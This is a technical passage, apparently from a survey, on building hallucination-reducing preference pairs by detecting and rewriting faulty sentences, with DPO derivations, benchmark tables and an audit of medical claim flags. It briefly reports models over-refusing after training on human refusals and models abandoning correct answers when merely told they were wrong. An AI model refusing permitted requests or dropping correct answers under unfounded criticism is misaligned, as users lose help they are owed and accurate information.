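In the second row, the detector only selects which summaries to rewrite, and the rewriter gets no information about which sentence is wrong. For Llama 3, this worked no better than rewriting every summary. Feedback without a detector barely helped Llama 3, and 97% of the summaries scored the same after rewriting as before, because the model that wrote the feedback had to find the errors as well as explain them. Feedback helped once MiniCheck had found the faulty sentences, and Llama 3 then did significantly better than in any of the other three conditions.

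GPT-4 did not need the same help and improved 25% of the summaries when it wrote its own feedback on every sentence. With GPT-4, the full system significantly outperformed only the general instruction. Longer summaries from a second data set, UltraChat, show much the same pattern.

A separate detector therefore seems to matter most when the rewriter is weak, as LLaVA was. With a current frontier model as the rewriter, the gap would probably be smaller than the one between 42.1% and 5.3%. The detector's findings could still help, since GPT-5 marked more supported text than unsupported text on RAGTruth when it had to find the errors itself. A rewriter with the same tendency would change many correct sentences.

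### When the rewriter cannot look up the answer

Even an exact flag is of limited use if the rewriter has no way to find the right value. In a correction experiment by Sawczyn and colleagues, 64% of the sentences in GPT-4o's corrected biographies were still not factual when the model was given a list of the false facts, and 70% when it was given a list of the wrong sentences.

GPT-4o received only the biography, the list of errors, and the prompt that had produced the biography. The prompt contained no facts beyond the person's name. Only the GPT-4o judge that assessed the results had access to the real Wikipedia biography.

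The detector cannot supply the missing facts either. It checks whether a fact also appears in several other answers to the same prompt. This assumes that a model's answers tend to agree on facts it has learned and differ on fabricated ones. If one answer gives Leeds as a musician's birthplace and the others name five different cities, Leeds is probably wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which city is right.

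Weak detection probably doesn't explain the poor corrections. The best version of the detector scored 93.4 on a measure of how well it ranks false facts above true ones, compared with 65.8 for random guessing. GPT-4o mainly lacked knowledge of the people in the biographies.

Without a list of errors, GPT-4o seems to have barely improved the biographies. Human annotators had found errors in about 73% of the original sentences, and after GPT-4o's corrections the judge rated 74% as not factual. The 73% is an estimate based on the score of a random detector on the same data, which should roughly equal the share of sentences with errors. The two figures come from different judges, so they are only roughly comparable.

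GPT-4o could also decline to correct a sentence, but did so only 4% to 5% of the time. A rewriter that lacks the facts and rarely declines will often replace one error with another.

#### A correct flag with no correct value

If the detector correctly flags the earlier sentence that dates the Marrow Lane footbridge's closure to 2009 instead of 2008, the rewriter's options for correcting it, and therefore the resulting preference pair, depend on what else the rewriter receives.

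| Information available to the rewriter | Likely correction | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The passage | "It closed in 2008…" | Supported |
| No passage. Reason: "The passage gives 2008." | "It closed in 2008…" | Supported |
| No passage. Reason: "The passage gives 2007." | "It closed in 2007…" | Unsupported, because the detector misread the passage |
| No passage. Reason: "The passage does not support 2009." | "It closed in 2010…" | Unsupported, because the rewriter guessed |

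In the last row, both the flag and the reason are correct. The rewriter can see from the rest of the answer that the bridge opened in 1931 and reopened in 2011, so the bridge must have closed between those years. Even if the rewriter assumes that it closed in one of the years from 2001 to 2010, ruling out 2009 leaves nine years, so a random guess would be right one time in nine.

If the rewriter picks 2010, the pair trains the model to prefer one wrong year to another. The safest option is to leave the year out and write that the bridge later closed because of the rust. The passage supports that sentence, but the answer now omits a date that the passage could have supplied.

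The third row shows a second reason to give the rewriter the source. The detector misread the year, and the rewriter could avoid copying that mistake only by checking the passage.

The image pipeline's rewriter may depend heavily on the detector's reasons to correct an answer. In the tennis example, each reason includes the right value as well as the wrong one, such as blue chairs instead of green. A detector trained on labels like these will tend to supply a replacement along with the flag. This makes rewriting easy, but the detector has to read the correct detail from the image, which the original model failed to do. The detector's 87.3% accuracy at spotting faulty segments does not measure how often its replacements are right.

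#### Contradicted claims and claims without evidence

Even with access to the source, a rewriter cannot always replace an error with the correct information. The bridge passage gives the year of the closure but not the cost of the repairs. A rewriter can therefore use it to confirm that the £2 million figure is unsupported, but not to find a figure to replace it.

*FactCorrector* (Carnerero-Cano, Pronesti and colleagues, 2026) handles the two kinds of error differently. It corrects finished answers for readers, using evidence from sources such as web search. It first splits an answer into claims and retrieves relevant passages. Another model then labels each passage as supporting or contradicting a claim and estimates how likely that relationship is.

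Each claim starts with a 0.5 probability of being true. Supporting passages raise the probability and contradicting ones lower it, with more weight given to reliable sources. The system labels a claim true if its final probability is above 0.5, false if it is below, and unverified if it is still exactly 0.5, as it would be if no passage supported or contradicted the claim.

The rewriter receives the false claims with the passages connected to them, so it can look up the correct value. It also receives the unverified claims, which it should leave out of the new answer. It would therefore change the wrong closing year to 2008 and delete the sentence about the cost.

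Carnerero-Cano and colleagues give the rewriter every passage connected to a false claim, including passages retrieved for other claims. An earlier system, RAC, corrects each claim using only the passages retrieved for that claim. The wider selection could help with the bridge, for instance, if a page found while checking the opening date also mentioned the closure.

A rewriter's memory is also the wrong standard for correcting training data. Suppose an answer says that repairs to a real bridge cost £2 million, and GPT-4 Turbo replaces that false figure with the true one, £1.4 million, from memory. The answer would then be true but still unsupported, because the passage contains no cost. Using it as a chosen response would teach the model to add facts from memory, which the training is meant to reduce.

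A prompt can forbid the rewriter from replacing an error with a fact that is true but missing from the source. In one of the simpler methods that Carnerero-Cano and colleagues used for comparison, the prompt requires the model to rely on the retrieved passages and ignore what it already knows. The RAG-HAT prompt for flagged answers has no such instruction, so the detector, which checks each rewrite before training, has to catch these replacements.

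## How the pairs are assembled and what training on them achieved

To assemble a preference pair, the pipeline simply stores the prompt with both answers and marks the rewrite as chosen and the original as rejected. Developers make a more important decision earlier, when they choose which model will write the original answers. Xiao and colleagues collected these answers from the model they were about to train, which was LLaVA-1.5 in the first experiment and Qwen-VL-Chat, another open vision-language model, when they repeated it.

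The DPO loss explains this choice because it measures changes in log probability. A thousandfold cut in a rejected sentence's probability lowers the loss by the same amount whether the probability falls from 10% to 0.01% or from one in a million to one in a billion, but only the first cut changes what users see. If another model wrote the rejected answers, much of the training may go into suppressing sentences that the trained model would never have produced.

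Song and colleagues made the same argument for RAG-HAT but only partly followed it. They had Qwen1.5-4B-Chat, the small model they wanted to train, write new answers to prompts from three collections. They also kept the answers included in RAGTruth, which GPT and Llama models had written.

| Prompts | Model that wrote the original answers | Rewrite pairs | Deleted-sentence pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
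| XSum (BBC news) | Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 1,840 | 514 |
| MS MARCO (web questions) | Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 2,465 | 740 |
| RAGTruth | Qwen1.5-4B-Chat | 1,590 | 465 |
| RAGTruth | GPT and Llama models | 9,275 | 2,832 |
| Total | | 15,170 | 4,551 |

Of the 19,721 pairs, 12,107 (61%) come from other models' answers. Song and colleagues report no separate results for these pairs, so it is unclear how much they helped. The deleted-sentence pairs in the last column were added to the basic design to stop the model from learning to write less.

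### Why the edited words carry the signal

Because an answer's log probability is a sum over its tokens, the change since training began is also a sum, with one term per token:

$$\Delta(y)=\sum_{t}\delta_t(y),\qquad \delta_t(y)=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t\mid x,\,y_{<t})}$$

Here $y_t$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ is everything before it in the answer. Suppose the chosen and rejected responses begin with the same $k$ tokens. At each of those positions the token, the prompt and the preceding text are identical, so $\delta_t(y_w)=\delta_t(y_l)$. These terms cancel when DPO subtracts one total from the other:

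$$\Delta(y_w)-\Delta(y_l)=\sum_{t>k}\delta_t(y_w)-\sum_{t>k}\delta_t(y_l)$$

The shared opening therefore adds nothing to the loss for that pair or to the gradient, which determines how training adjusts the model. The opening's probability can still drift, because the same weights produce all of the model's text.

Take the answer that dates the Marrow Lane footbridge's closure to 2009, with a rewrite that changes the year to 2008 and nothing else. If each year is a single token and $c$ stands for the prompt and everything before the year, the two terms for the year combine into

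$$\log\frac{\pi_\theta(2008\mid c)}{\pi_\theta(2009\mid c)}-\log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(2008\mid c)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(2009\mid c)}$$

At this position, DPO compares the odds of the two years in the same context. Suppose the model initially gives a 60% probability to 2009 and 30% to 2008, and training swaps the two figures. The log odds of 2008 over 2009, relative to the initial model, rise from 0 to $\log 4$, or about 1.39. With $\beta$ at 0.1 and no other changes, the loss falls only from 0.69 to 0.63, so training keeps raising the odds of the right year well after it has become the more likely one.

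The words after the year are the same in both answers, but their terms cancel only approximately because the preceding text differs. "Because inspectors had found rust" is about as likely after 2008 as after 2009. But if the rewriter left "the 2009 closure" unchanged in a later sentence, training on the pair would reward the model for contradicting itself.

The same arithmetic makes the rewriter's errors more harmful than the detector's misses. If the rewriter wrongly changes 2009 to 2010, training raises the odds of 2010 because the two answers differ at that year. If the detector misses an error in the opening sentence, such as dating the bridge to 1913 instead of 1931, the sentence appears in both answers before the first edit. Its terms therefore cancel, and the pair neither encourages nor discourages the error. Counting errors in the chosen responses would give both mistakes equal weight.

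### How small the revisions are

The less a rewriter changes, the more text the two answers share, and shared text cancels out in the comparison between them. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions*, tested whether pairs with small differences also train models better. Their method, CLAIR, has no detector. GPT-4 Turbo revises an answer from Llama-3-8B-Instruct for clarity, correctness and engagement, with as few changes as possible. For comparison, they built three other sets of pairs from the same 32,000 prompts.

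They measured the similarity of the two answers in each pair in two ways. *Jaccard similarity* is the number of distinct tokens that appear in both answers, divided by the number that appear in either. *Levenshtein distance* is the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one answer into the other. The last two columns of the table show the gain, in percentage points, on MixEval-Hard, a set of difficult questions with known answers. Each gain comes from the best of 18 saved versions of the model.

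| How the pair was made | Jaccard similarity | Levenshtein distance | Gain with DPO | Gain with APO-zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama's answer and GPT-4 Turbo's revision of it (CLAIR) | 43.1% | 1,108 | +0.55 | +7.65 |
| Two Llama answers, ranked by GPT-4 Turbo | 39.1% | 1,258 | +4.00 | +4.65 |
| Two answers from other models, already ranked | 18.1% | 1,203 | +1.10 | +0.80 |
| Llama's answer and a new one from GPT-4 Turbo | 24.4% | 1,607 | −5.00 | −1.70 |

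The revisions produced the most similar pairs on both measures. But an edit distance of over 1,100 characters is large for a "minimal" revision, and two independent answers from Llama shared nearly as much vocabulary as the revised pairs did.

A revision can add unsupported claims while correcting an error. In one published example, the prompt contained a table of five restaurants, and Llama's answer in one place gave the number in Paris as only two. GPT-4 Turbo corrected this to three, but it also added a remark about the city's "iconic status as a culinary capital", which the table doesn't support. In a pipeline for answers about documents, the remark would be a correction harm, and DPO would push the model towards it along with the right count. An instruction to make answers more engaging probably leads to such additions, and neither the image pipeline nor RAG-HAT needs that instruction.

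Comparing the first and last rows gives the best evidence for revising. GPT-4 Turbo wrote the chosen responses for both sets, but training on its new answers made Llama worse. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues explain that training will "exploit any difference between winning and losing outputs", and two separately written answers differ in many ways unrelated to quality.

However, the large gain from CLAIR depended on replacing DPO. Because DPO only widens the gap between the two answers, the chosen response can become less probable as long as the rejected one falls further. D'Oosterlinck and colleagues designed APO-zero to push the chosen response up and the rejected one down separately:

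$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{APO-zero}}=-\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_w)\big)+\sigma\big(\beta\Delta(y_l)\big)$$

On a later version of MixEval-Hard, the choice of loss mattered much less for the CLAIR pairs, with best gains of 5.05 points for DPO and 5.95 for APO-zero. Training Llama with DPO on ranked pairs of its own answers raised its score by 5.20 points. These results favor using a revision over a new answer from a stronger model, but they don't show that DPO works better on revisions than on ranked samples.

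### Giving both answers the same style

A rewriter can also leave traces of its own style. Zhao and colleagues had this problem with HA-DPO, where GPT-4 corrected image descriptions written by smaller models. Only the chosen responses then sounded like GPT-4, so a model could lower the loss by copying that style without becoming more accurate. In their tests, training on such pairs eventually made the model repeat the same word or sentence.

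To solve this, they had GPT-4 paraphrase both descriptions three times, telling it to keep every detail and add nothing. This produced 6,000 chosen and 6,000 rejected descriptions from 2,000 images, and they converted some of the material into about 10,000 further question-and-answer pairs. To test the effect, they trained MiniGPT-4 and measured the share of four-word sequences in its descriptions that were distinct. A low share means that the model repeats itself. Before training, the share was 98.0%.

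| $\beta$ | Without matching styles | With matching styles |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25.9% | 90.0% |
| 0.3 | 62.3% | 93.4% |
| 0.5 | 74.6% | 93.9% |
| 1.0 | 91.8% | 95.4% |

The difference is greatest at a low $\beta$, which lets the trained model move furthest from the reference model. At $\beta = 1.0$, it stays close enough that mismatched styles do little damage.

Paraphrasing both answers has its own drawbacks. The two versions usually diverge within the first few words, so almost nothing cancels between them and the correction is only one of many differences. The rejected response also contains the trained model's errors in GPT-4's words, which weakens the case for using the model's own answers.

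The paraphrases also do not always hide which answer was chosen. In a published example about a photograph of skiers, GPT-4's first paraphrase of the rejected description is 83 words long and its first paraphrase of the chosen one is 38, so length alone would distinguish them. GPT-4 was also instructed to add nothing, but it wrote that the skiers "joyfully descend".

The gains from HA-DPO were modest. The share of unsupported sentences in LLaVA-1.5's descriptions fell from 36.7% to 34.0%, and two other models improved by two to three percentage points.

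Liu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Hallucination Through Theory-Consistent Symmetric Multimodal Preference Optimization*, also used a single writer for both answers. Their method, SymMPO, builds its basic pairs in four steps:

1. Qwen2.5-VL-32B, an open vision-language model, writes a detailed caption for the image.
2. The model to be trained gives several answers to the prompt.
3. DeepSeek-V3, a language model, compares the answers with the caption and extracts the claims that agree with it and those that do not.
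4. DeepSeek-V3 writes the chosen response from the first group of claims and the rejected response from the second.

Liu and colleagues present this only as a way to save money and computation, but it should also make the styles match. The errors still come from the trained model, although the sentences do not. The two answers may share little content, because one contains only claims that passed the comparison and the other only claims that failed.

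The third step uses the caption in place of the image, so a mistake or omission in the caption can put a claim in the wrong group. Liu and colleagues say their captions tend to miss fine visual details, and they suggest this is why the SymMPO model unexpectedly did worse than plain DPO on Object HalBench, a benchmark that counts invented objects in image descriptions. An invented object appeared in 19.5% of the SymMPO model's responses, compared with 12.9% for plain DPO. But they trained both models on data from the same pipeline, so noisy captions cannot be the whole explanation.

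SymMPO also adds a loss term that keeps the chosen response from becoming less probable, much as APO-zero does. Without this term, the share of answers with unsupported content on another benchmark, MMHal-Bench, rose from 42.7% to 59.4%. Plain DPO has no such term, so a pipeline that relies on it can make its corrected answers less probable.

### Pairs that discourage short answers

Deleting an unsupported sentence is often the only safe correction, but it makes the chosen response shorter than the rejected one. If most pairs in a data set differ this way, the model can lower the loss by writing less in general. Song and colleagues noticed that models trained on their rewrites produced less content, which reduced errors but also made the answers worse.

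They responded with what they call "overly cautious penalization". For some of the rewrites, they deleted one sentence at random and used the shortened version as the rejected response, keeping the full rewrite as the chosen one. They made 4,551 of these pairs, about three for every ten ordinary ones.

The loss works on them in the same way as before. With the bridge answer, deleting the third sentence of the rewrite gives this pair:

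| Chosen | Rejected |
|---|---|
| The footbridge opened in 1931. | The footbridge opened in 1931. |
| It closed in 2008 because inspectors had found rust in the cables. | It closed in 2008 because inspectors had found rust in the cables. |
| The closure lasted about three years. | *(deleted)* |
| Walkers and cyclists regained the bridge in 2011. | Walkers and cyclists regained the bridge in 2011. |

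The first two sentences cancel because both responses contain them. At the next position, training makes the sentence about the length of the closure more likely than skipping to the reopening. If the deleted sentence were the last one, training would teach the model to continue instead of stopping.

This design removes the protection that ordinary pairs give against missed errors. In an ordinary pair, an unsupported sentence that the detector misses appears in both the original and the rewrite, so its effect on training mostly cancels. Here, if the random deletion removes such a sentence, only the chosen response contains it, and training pushes the model towards the error. If 2% of the sentences in the chosen responses were unsupported, about 90 of the 4,551 pairs would reward an unsupported sentence. Developers could reduce this risk by deleting only sentences that pass a stricter detector.

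The evidence that the deleted-sentence pairs help is indirect, because Song and colleagues did not directly compare models trained with and without them. In the WebGLM test described earlier, the fully trained model won 51.5% of comparisons against a version trained without defensive advice, and 54.1% against a version that also lacked the deleted-sentence pairs. Song and colleagues credit the pairs with the 2.6-point difference, which could easily be chance. They give no figures for answer length or for how much of the source the answers covered.

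*Coverage-Controlled Preference Mining from Noisy Claim Verification for Evidence-Grounded Generation* (2026) addresses the same problem when selecting pairs. Its method, VERI-DPO, uses a detector's verdicts on individual claims to build pairs of summaries, with controls on coverage and degenerate text. These controls should make it harder for a summary to become the chosen response just by leaving things out.

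### Weighting errors by severity

Plain DPO treats a wrong shirt color and an invented person in the same way. Xiao and colleagues wanted serious errors to count for more, so they used the severity scores from their detector to weight the rejected response. For an answer with $T$ sentences, the weight is the average of the scores $\text{HS}_j$, with supported sentences counting as 0:

$$S=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j=1}^{T}\text{HS}_j$$

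They then put this weight in front of the rejected response's term in the loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=-\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta(y_w)-S\,\Delta(y_l)]\big)$$

If the five sentences of an answer have severities of 3, 1, 0, 0 and 0, the weight is $4/5$, or 0.8. In the earlier example, training raised the log probability of the chosen response by 5 and lowered that of the rejected response by 5. Plain DPO multiplies the difference of 10 by a $\beta$ of 0.1, which gives a loss of 0.31. With the weight, the difference is $5+0.8\times5=9$ and the loss is 0.34.

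As Xiao and colleagues say, the weight penalizes answers with worse errors more than it penalizes other answers, but any weight below 1 penalizes the rejected response less than plain DPO does. At the first update, this answer receives 80% of the usual downward push, even though it contains an error of the highest severity. The penalty exceeds plain DPO's only when the severities add up to more than the number of sentences.

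Averaging also makes the weight depend on the answer's length. A single error of severity 3 gives a weight of 0.6 in a five-sentence answer but 0.3 in a ten-sentence one, so the same invented person counts for half as much in a description twice as long. Xiao and colleagues divide by the number of sentences to keep long answers from getting high weights just for their length.

The documentation for Xiao and colleagues' released code matches the published formula. By default, the code applies the severity score only to the rejected response, sets $\beta$ to 0.1, and makes two passes through the data.

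The weight has a further effect that follows from the token-by-token form of the loss. Let $P$ be the total change for the shared opening, and let $A$ and $B$ be the changes for the rest of the chosen and rejected responses. The expression inside the loss becomes

$$(P+A)-S\,(P+B)=(1-S)\,P+A-S\,B$$

With plain DPO, $S$ is 1 and $P$ disappears. With any other weight, part of it remains.

| Severities in a five-sentence answer | Weight | Push against the rejected response at the first update, compared with plain DPO | Effect on the shared opening |
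|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 0.2 | 20% | Training makes it more probable |
| 3, 1, 0, 0, 0 | 0.8 | 80% | Training makes it slightly more probable |
| 3, 2, 0, 0, 0 | 1.0 | 100% | None |
| 3, 3, 2, 0, 0 | 1.6 | 160% | Training makes it less probable |

For most answers with only a few errors, the weight is below 1, and training reinforces the text that the rewriter left unchanged. This is useful if that text is correct, but it also reinforces any errors the detector missed. For answers with many serious errors, training instead suppresses supported sentences along with the bad ones. Xiao and colleagues do not discuss this side effect.

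The weighting lowered the share of LLaVA-1.5's responses with invented objects by only one or two percentage points. The average severity of the remaining errors, rated by GPT-4V on a scale from 0 to 3, fell from 0.65 to 0.60. *DA-DPO* (Qiu) instead weights pairs by difficulty, giving less influence to those the model already distinguishes easily.

### Results on image descriptions

The models in these experiments are now several generations old, so the results are mainly useful for showing how much this kind of training could change a weak model. The table shows Xiao and colleagues' main figures for LLaVA-1.5, with GPT-4V for comparison.

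| Measure | LLaVA-1.5 before training | After plain DPO | After severity-weighted DPO | GPT-4V |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object HalBench: responses with invented objects | 46.3% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 13.6% |
| Object HalBench: invented objects among all those mentioned | 22.6% | 3.6% | 3.2% | 7.3% |
| AMBER: responses with invented objects | 36.4% | 15.5% | 13.4% | 30.7% |
| AMBER: share of the objects in the image that responses mention | 51.0% | 47.8% | 47.3% | 67.1% |

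These figures are relative reductions of 89% on Object HalBench and 63% on AMBER. The paper's abstract gives 76.3% and 36.1%, which do not follow from its table.

The trained model invented objects less often than GPT-4V did, but it also described far less of each picture. Its coverage on AMBER fell from 51.0% to 47.3%, so some of the improvement could come from saying less. *Precision Is Not Faithfulness* (2026) found that scores based only on the accuracy of what a model says reward it for leaving things out, and that including coverage changes which models score best.

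For LLaVA, the loss of coverage seems too small to explain most of the improvement. The model mentioned about 7% fewer of the objects present, while the share of mentioned objects that were invented fell from 7.8% to 2.1% on AMBER. Omitting objects at random would not change that share, so the model may have learned to omit those for which its confidence was lowest.

Qwen-VL-Chat improved less but kept more of its coverage. With severity weighting, its hallucination rate fell from 36.0% to 11.0% on Object HalBench and from 31.0% to 19.0% on AMBER, while coverage fell from 53.2% to 52.4%. Xiao and colleagues also trained LLaVA with coarser feedback from GPT-4V instead of sentence-level findings. This version had rates of 17.0% on Object HalBench and 27.3% on AMBER, and its coverage rose to 53.6%. Training on the sentence-level findings removed far more errors but reduced coverage.

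The improvement was greatest for errors about whether objects existed and how many there were, and limited for errors about actions and relationships between objects. Xiao and colleagues suggest that their pairs contained few relationship errors, and that such errors are harder to fix. A pipeline can train a model only on the kinds of mistakes that its detector finds and its rewriter corrects.

Liu and colleagues later tested the released model on five benchmarks and largely confirmed the main result. Its hallucination rate on Object HalBench was 5.4%, against 51.2% for the original LLaVA-1.5-13B. On MMHal-Bench, which covers a wider range of questions, the share of answers with unsupported content fell less, from 59.4% to 50.0%. On HallusionBench, which includes optical illusions and misleading charts, overall accuracy dropped slightly, from 43.5% to 41.6%. The training therefore helped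 most with detailed image description, one of the two tasks that supplied the pairs.

### Results on answers about documents

Song and colleagues trained Qwen1.5-4B-Chat on their 19,721 pairs for one pass, with a fairly high $\beta$ of 0.8. Their own detector, GPT-4 Turbo and human annotators each measured the share of answers containing unsupported text. They also tested a simple alternative without training, in which the original model writes one new answer if the detector flags the first.

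| Test set | Judge | Original model | One new attempt if flagged | After training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth, 450 answers | RAG-HAT's detector | 36.9% | – | 22.7% |
| RAGTruth, 450 answers | GPT-4 Turbo | 51.3% | 44.2% | 41.3% |
| RAGTruth, 450 answers | Human annotators | 34.4% | – | 25.7% |
| WebGLM, 1,000 answers | RAG-HAT's detector | 21.3% | – | 12.0% |
| WebGLM, 1,000 answers | GPT-4 Turbo | 46.7% | 38.8% | 37.9% |

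The relative reduction in faulty answers on RAGTruth was 38.5% when measured with the detector, 25.3% according to the annotators and 19.5% according to GPT-4 Turbo. The detector would be expected to show the largest reduction if the model had partly learned to write answers that pass it, since the same detector was used to select what the rewriter had to fix. The annotators' figure is the most trustworthy, and corresponds to a drop from about 155 faulty answers before training to 116 afterwards, which is too large to put down to chance.

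In GPT-4 Turbo's evaluation, the simple alternative of generating a new answer achieved about 70% of the reduction on RAGTruth and 90% on WebGLM. Song and colleagues point out that a second attempt doubles the generation time and makes it difficult to show an answer while the model is still writing it. For a product that needs fast replies, this is a good reason to train the model instead. But the figures provide little evidence that training on rewrites produces much more accurate answers than a second attempt.

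The trained model also came out ahead in comparisons of answer quality.

| Test set | Judge | Trained model wins | Original model wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| RAGTruth | GPT-4 Turbo | 57.3% | 41.1% |
| RAGTruth | Human annotators | 40.8% | 33.2% |
| WebGLM | GPT-4 Turbo | 58.5% | 39.5% |

The annotators called about a quarter of the comparisons a tie, and their preference for the trained model was much weaker than GPT-4 Turbo's. If they judged all 450 answers, that preference falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. The judging criteria were how accurately each answer reflected the details of the prompt and how well it followed the guidelines. An answer with fewer errors should win on accuracy, so these results are not separate evidence that such an answer kept its useful content.

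### Building pairs with newer models

Several 2026 systems still contrast a supported answer with an unsupported one but no longer use a rewriter. *HII-DPO* (2026) is the closest to the older pipelines. The model to be trained writes both answers, and GroundingDINO, a program that locates named objects in an image, searches for the objects they mention. Text that mentions an object it cannot find becomes a rejected response. Each pair consists of two single sentences, one accurate and one with at least one invented object, so training still concentrates on the error. Without a rewriter there can be no correction harm, but a correct sentence can still be rejected if GroundingDINO misses an object that is in the image.

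The November 2026 paper *Reducing Hallucinations in Multimodal LLMs with Modality-Aware Sparse Autoencoders* builds preference pairs from whole answers. In one experiment, the model writes four answers to each prompt, and the pipeline picks two at random, scores them, and makes the higher-scoring one the chosen response, breaking ties at random. This takes little compute and is easy to repeat as the model changes, but the better of two answers may still contain errors, which is the problem rewriting was originally meant to fix.

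*Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning* (2026) starts with existing pairs, labels each answer as factual or not, and adds synthetic answers that contain errors. The labels reveal when a pair is in the wrong order. On Qwen3-8B, a 2025 open model, the method reduced the rate of unsupported answers from 42.4% to 8.4%. Large reductions are therefore still possible with newer models and without rewriting, although these results can't be compared directly with those for LLaVA because the tests differ.

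Detect-then-rewrite pipelines are still used to correct finished text. In *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, a detector gives the model a list of contradicted claims to fix and a list of missing facts to add, and the model revises its text over a few rounds. With GPT-5.4-mini, the share of correct claims rose from 64.0% to 88.1%. The experiment did not produce training data, but a rewriter for preference pairs could use the same two lists. The pipelines of Xiao and colleagues and Song and colleagues gave their rewriters only errors and doubtful wording to work on, and did not instruct them to add missing content.

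Training on the model's own text can also avoid problems unrelated to rewriting errors. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) compares two kinds of chosen response for teaching a small language model to refuse unsafe requests. Training on human-written refusals, to which the model assigned low probability, made it refuse too often and forget other skills. Training on refusals that the model had written itself, with the help of a special prompt, did not have these effects.

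## What happens when a correct claim is flagged

When the detector flags a correct claim, the rewriter is instructed to fix something that is not wrong. Suppose the detector misreads the Marrow Lane passage and flags "Walkers and cyclists regained the bridge in 2011" with the reason "the passage gives 2008". In the passage, 2008 is the year of the closure. The rewriter can respond in three ways.

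| Rewriter's response | Chosen response | Rejected response | What the pair teaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Changes the year | "…regained the bridge in 2008." | "…regained the bridge in 2011." | To prefer a wrong year to the right one |
| Weakens the claim | "…later regained the bridge." | "…regained the bridge in 2011." | To leave out a correct year |
| Keeps the sentence | "…regained the bridge in 2011." | "…regained the bridge in 2011." | Nothing, because the sentences match |

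Changing the year is a correction harm. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) says that asking a model to rewrite a claim "creates a fresh opportunity to be wrong". After a false alarm, the rewrite risks adding an error and has none to remove.

### Why rewriters act on false alarms

A rewriter should keep a correct claim even when it is flagged, but language models often change a correct answer just because the prompt calls it wrong. Aneesh, Ibarraran and colleagues (2026), in *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning*, trained an 8-billion-parameter model to predict the products of chemical reactions. They then told it that its answers were wrong, whether or not they were. The message contained no chemistry, so the model should have ignored it. The fully trained model's accuracy was 41.1% after a neutral request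 to review its answers and 9.2 percentage points lower after the criticism.

The wording of the request matters too. In *When Should LLMs Trust Their Own Revisions?* (Zhang, 2026), 11 open models answered yes-or-no questions about a passage and then reconsidered under five different instructions. Average accuracy fell under all five, but least with a neutral prompt that told the model to keep its answer unless the passage clearly contradicted it. Stronger encouragement to switch increased both helpful and harmful changes, but harmful ones increased more.

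Even without a flag, a request for corrections can prompt unnecessary edits. In *CLFEC* (2026), a study of error correction in Chinese professional writing, models made the most unwarranted changes per sample in text that had no errors. They often justified these changes by calling the new wording "more formal".

A flag that comes with a replacement value is probably harder to resist. *Grounded verification of chemical and materials reasoning* (Polat, Kurban and colleagues, 2026) checked models' answers against scientific databases and gave the models the database value whenever the two disagreed. The models fixed 80% to 97% of the errors the checker caught, depending on the type of claim. But accepting corrections this readily can introduce errors when the checker is wrong. Claude Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.5 initially gave correct values for all 35 physical constants in one test, but their accuracy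 fell to 97.1% and 94.3% after correction. Every error that correction introduced into these two models' answers began with a false alarm, and updating an outdated reference value removed the problem.

Polat and colleagues also derive a formula for the share of claims that are wrong after correction. It uses the error rate $p$, the recall $r$ and the false-alarm rate $f$ from the earlier formula for precision. It also uses $s$, the share of flagged errors that the rewriter fixes, and $h$, the share of false alarms that it turns into errors.

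$$p_{\text{after}} = p\,(1-rs) + (1-p)\,f\,h$$

The first term covers errors that the detector missed or the rewriter failed to fix. The second covers new errors caused by false alarms. If the original text has no errors, the first term is zero and correction can only add errors.

### An audit of 606 flagged claims

Estimating $h$ requires people to check the flags. Masimov, Baghirli and Rashid (2026) did this in *Mitigating Hallucinations in Medical Question Answering on ESC Cardiology Guidelines* for a system that corrects medical answers for readers. The system uses the same detection and rewriting steps, but it does not produce training data.

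GPT-5.4 answered 160 questions from memory, in six or seven sentences each. Of these, 100 described a patient and 60 were about facts, such as the threshold for a diagnosis. GPT-4.1-mini, a smaller and cheaper model, was the detector. It split each answer into claims and compared each general medical claim with five passages retrieved from four guidelines of the European Society of Cardiology. It labeled a claim "refuted" if a passage clearly contradicted it. GPT-5.4 then rewrote the answer to fix the refuted claims, and the detector checked the new version. This repeated for up to three rounds of correction.

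Masimov and colleagues tested four retrieval set-ups. One searched the guidelines in large chunks. The other three used smaller chunks and searched all the guidelines, only the relevant guideline, or only the relevant section of it. They ran each set-up three times, producing 1,920 final answers in total.

They then audited all 606 claim instances that the detector had refuted in its first check.

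| Audit finding | Instances | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Real error: the claim contradicts the guidelines | 284 | 46.9% |
| Detector error: the claim is consistent with the guidelines | 235 | 38.8% |
| Another source supports the claim, and the guidelines do not directly contradict it | 50 | 8.3% |
| The claim follows a different version of the guideline | 37 | 6.1% |

By the paper's count, the detector's precision was therefore just under 47%. But a pipeline that trains a model to keep to its source should also flag claims that only another source or edition supports. On that basis, 371 of the 606 flags (61%) were justified. Only the other 235, which were detector errors, are false alarms in the sense used here.

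Many of these instances repeated a claim from another run or set-up. Grouping the repeats left 160 distinct claims, which happens to equal the number of questions. The next table shows what happened to each claim.

| Final state of the claim | Detector error | Real error | Supported by another source | Another guideline version | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct after rewriting | 18 | 38 | 3 | 6 | 65 |
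| Weakened | 17 | 8 | 11 | 0 | 36 |
| Correction harm | 15 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 19 |
| Unchanged despite the flag | 12 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 15 |
| Still flagged after the last round | 8 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 15 |
| Different outcomes across runs or set-ups | 5 | 2 | 3 | 0 | 10 |
| Total | 75 | 59 | 18 | 8 | 160 |

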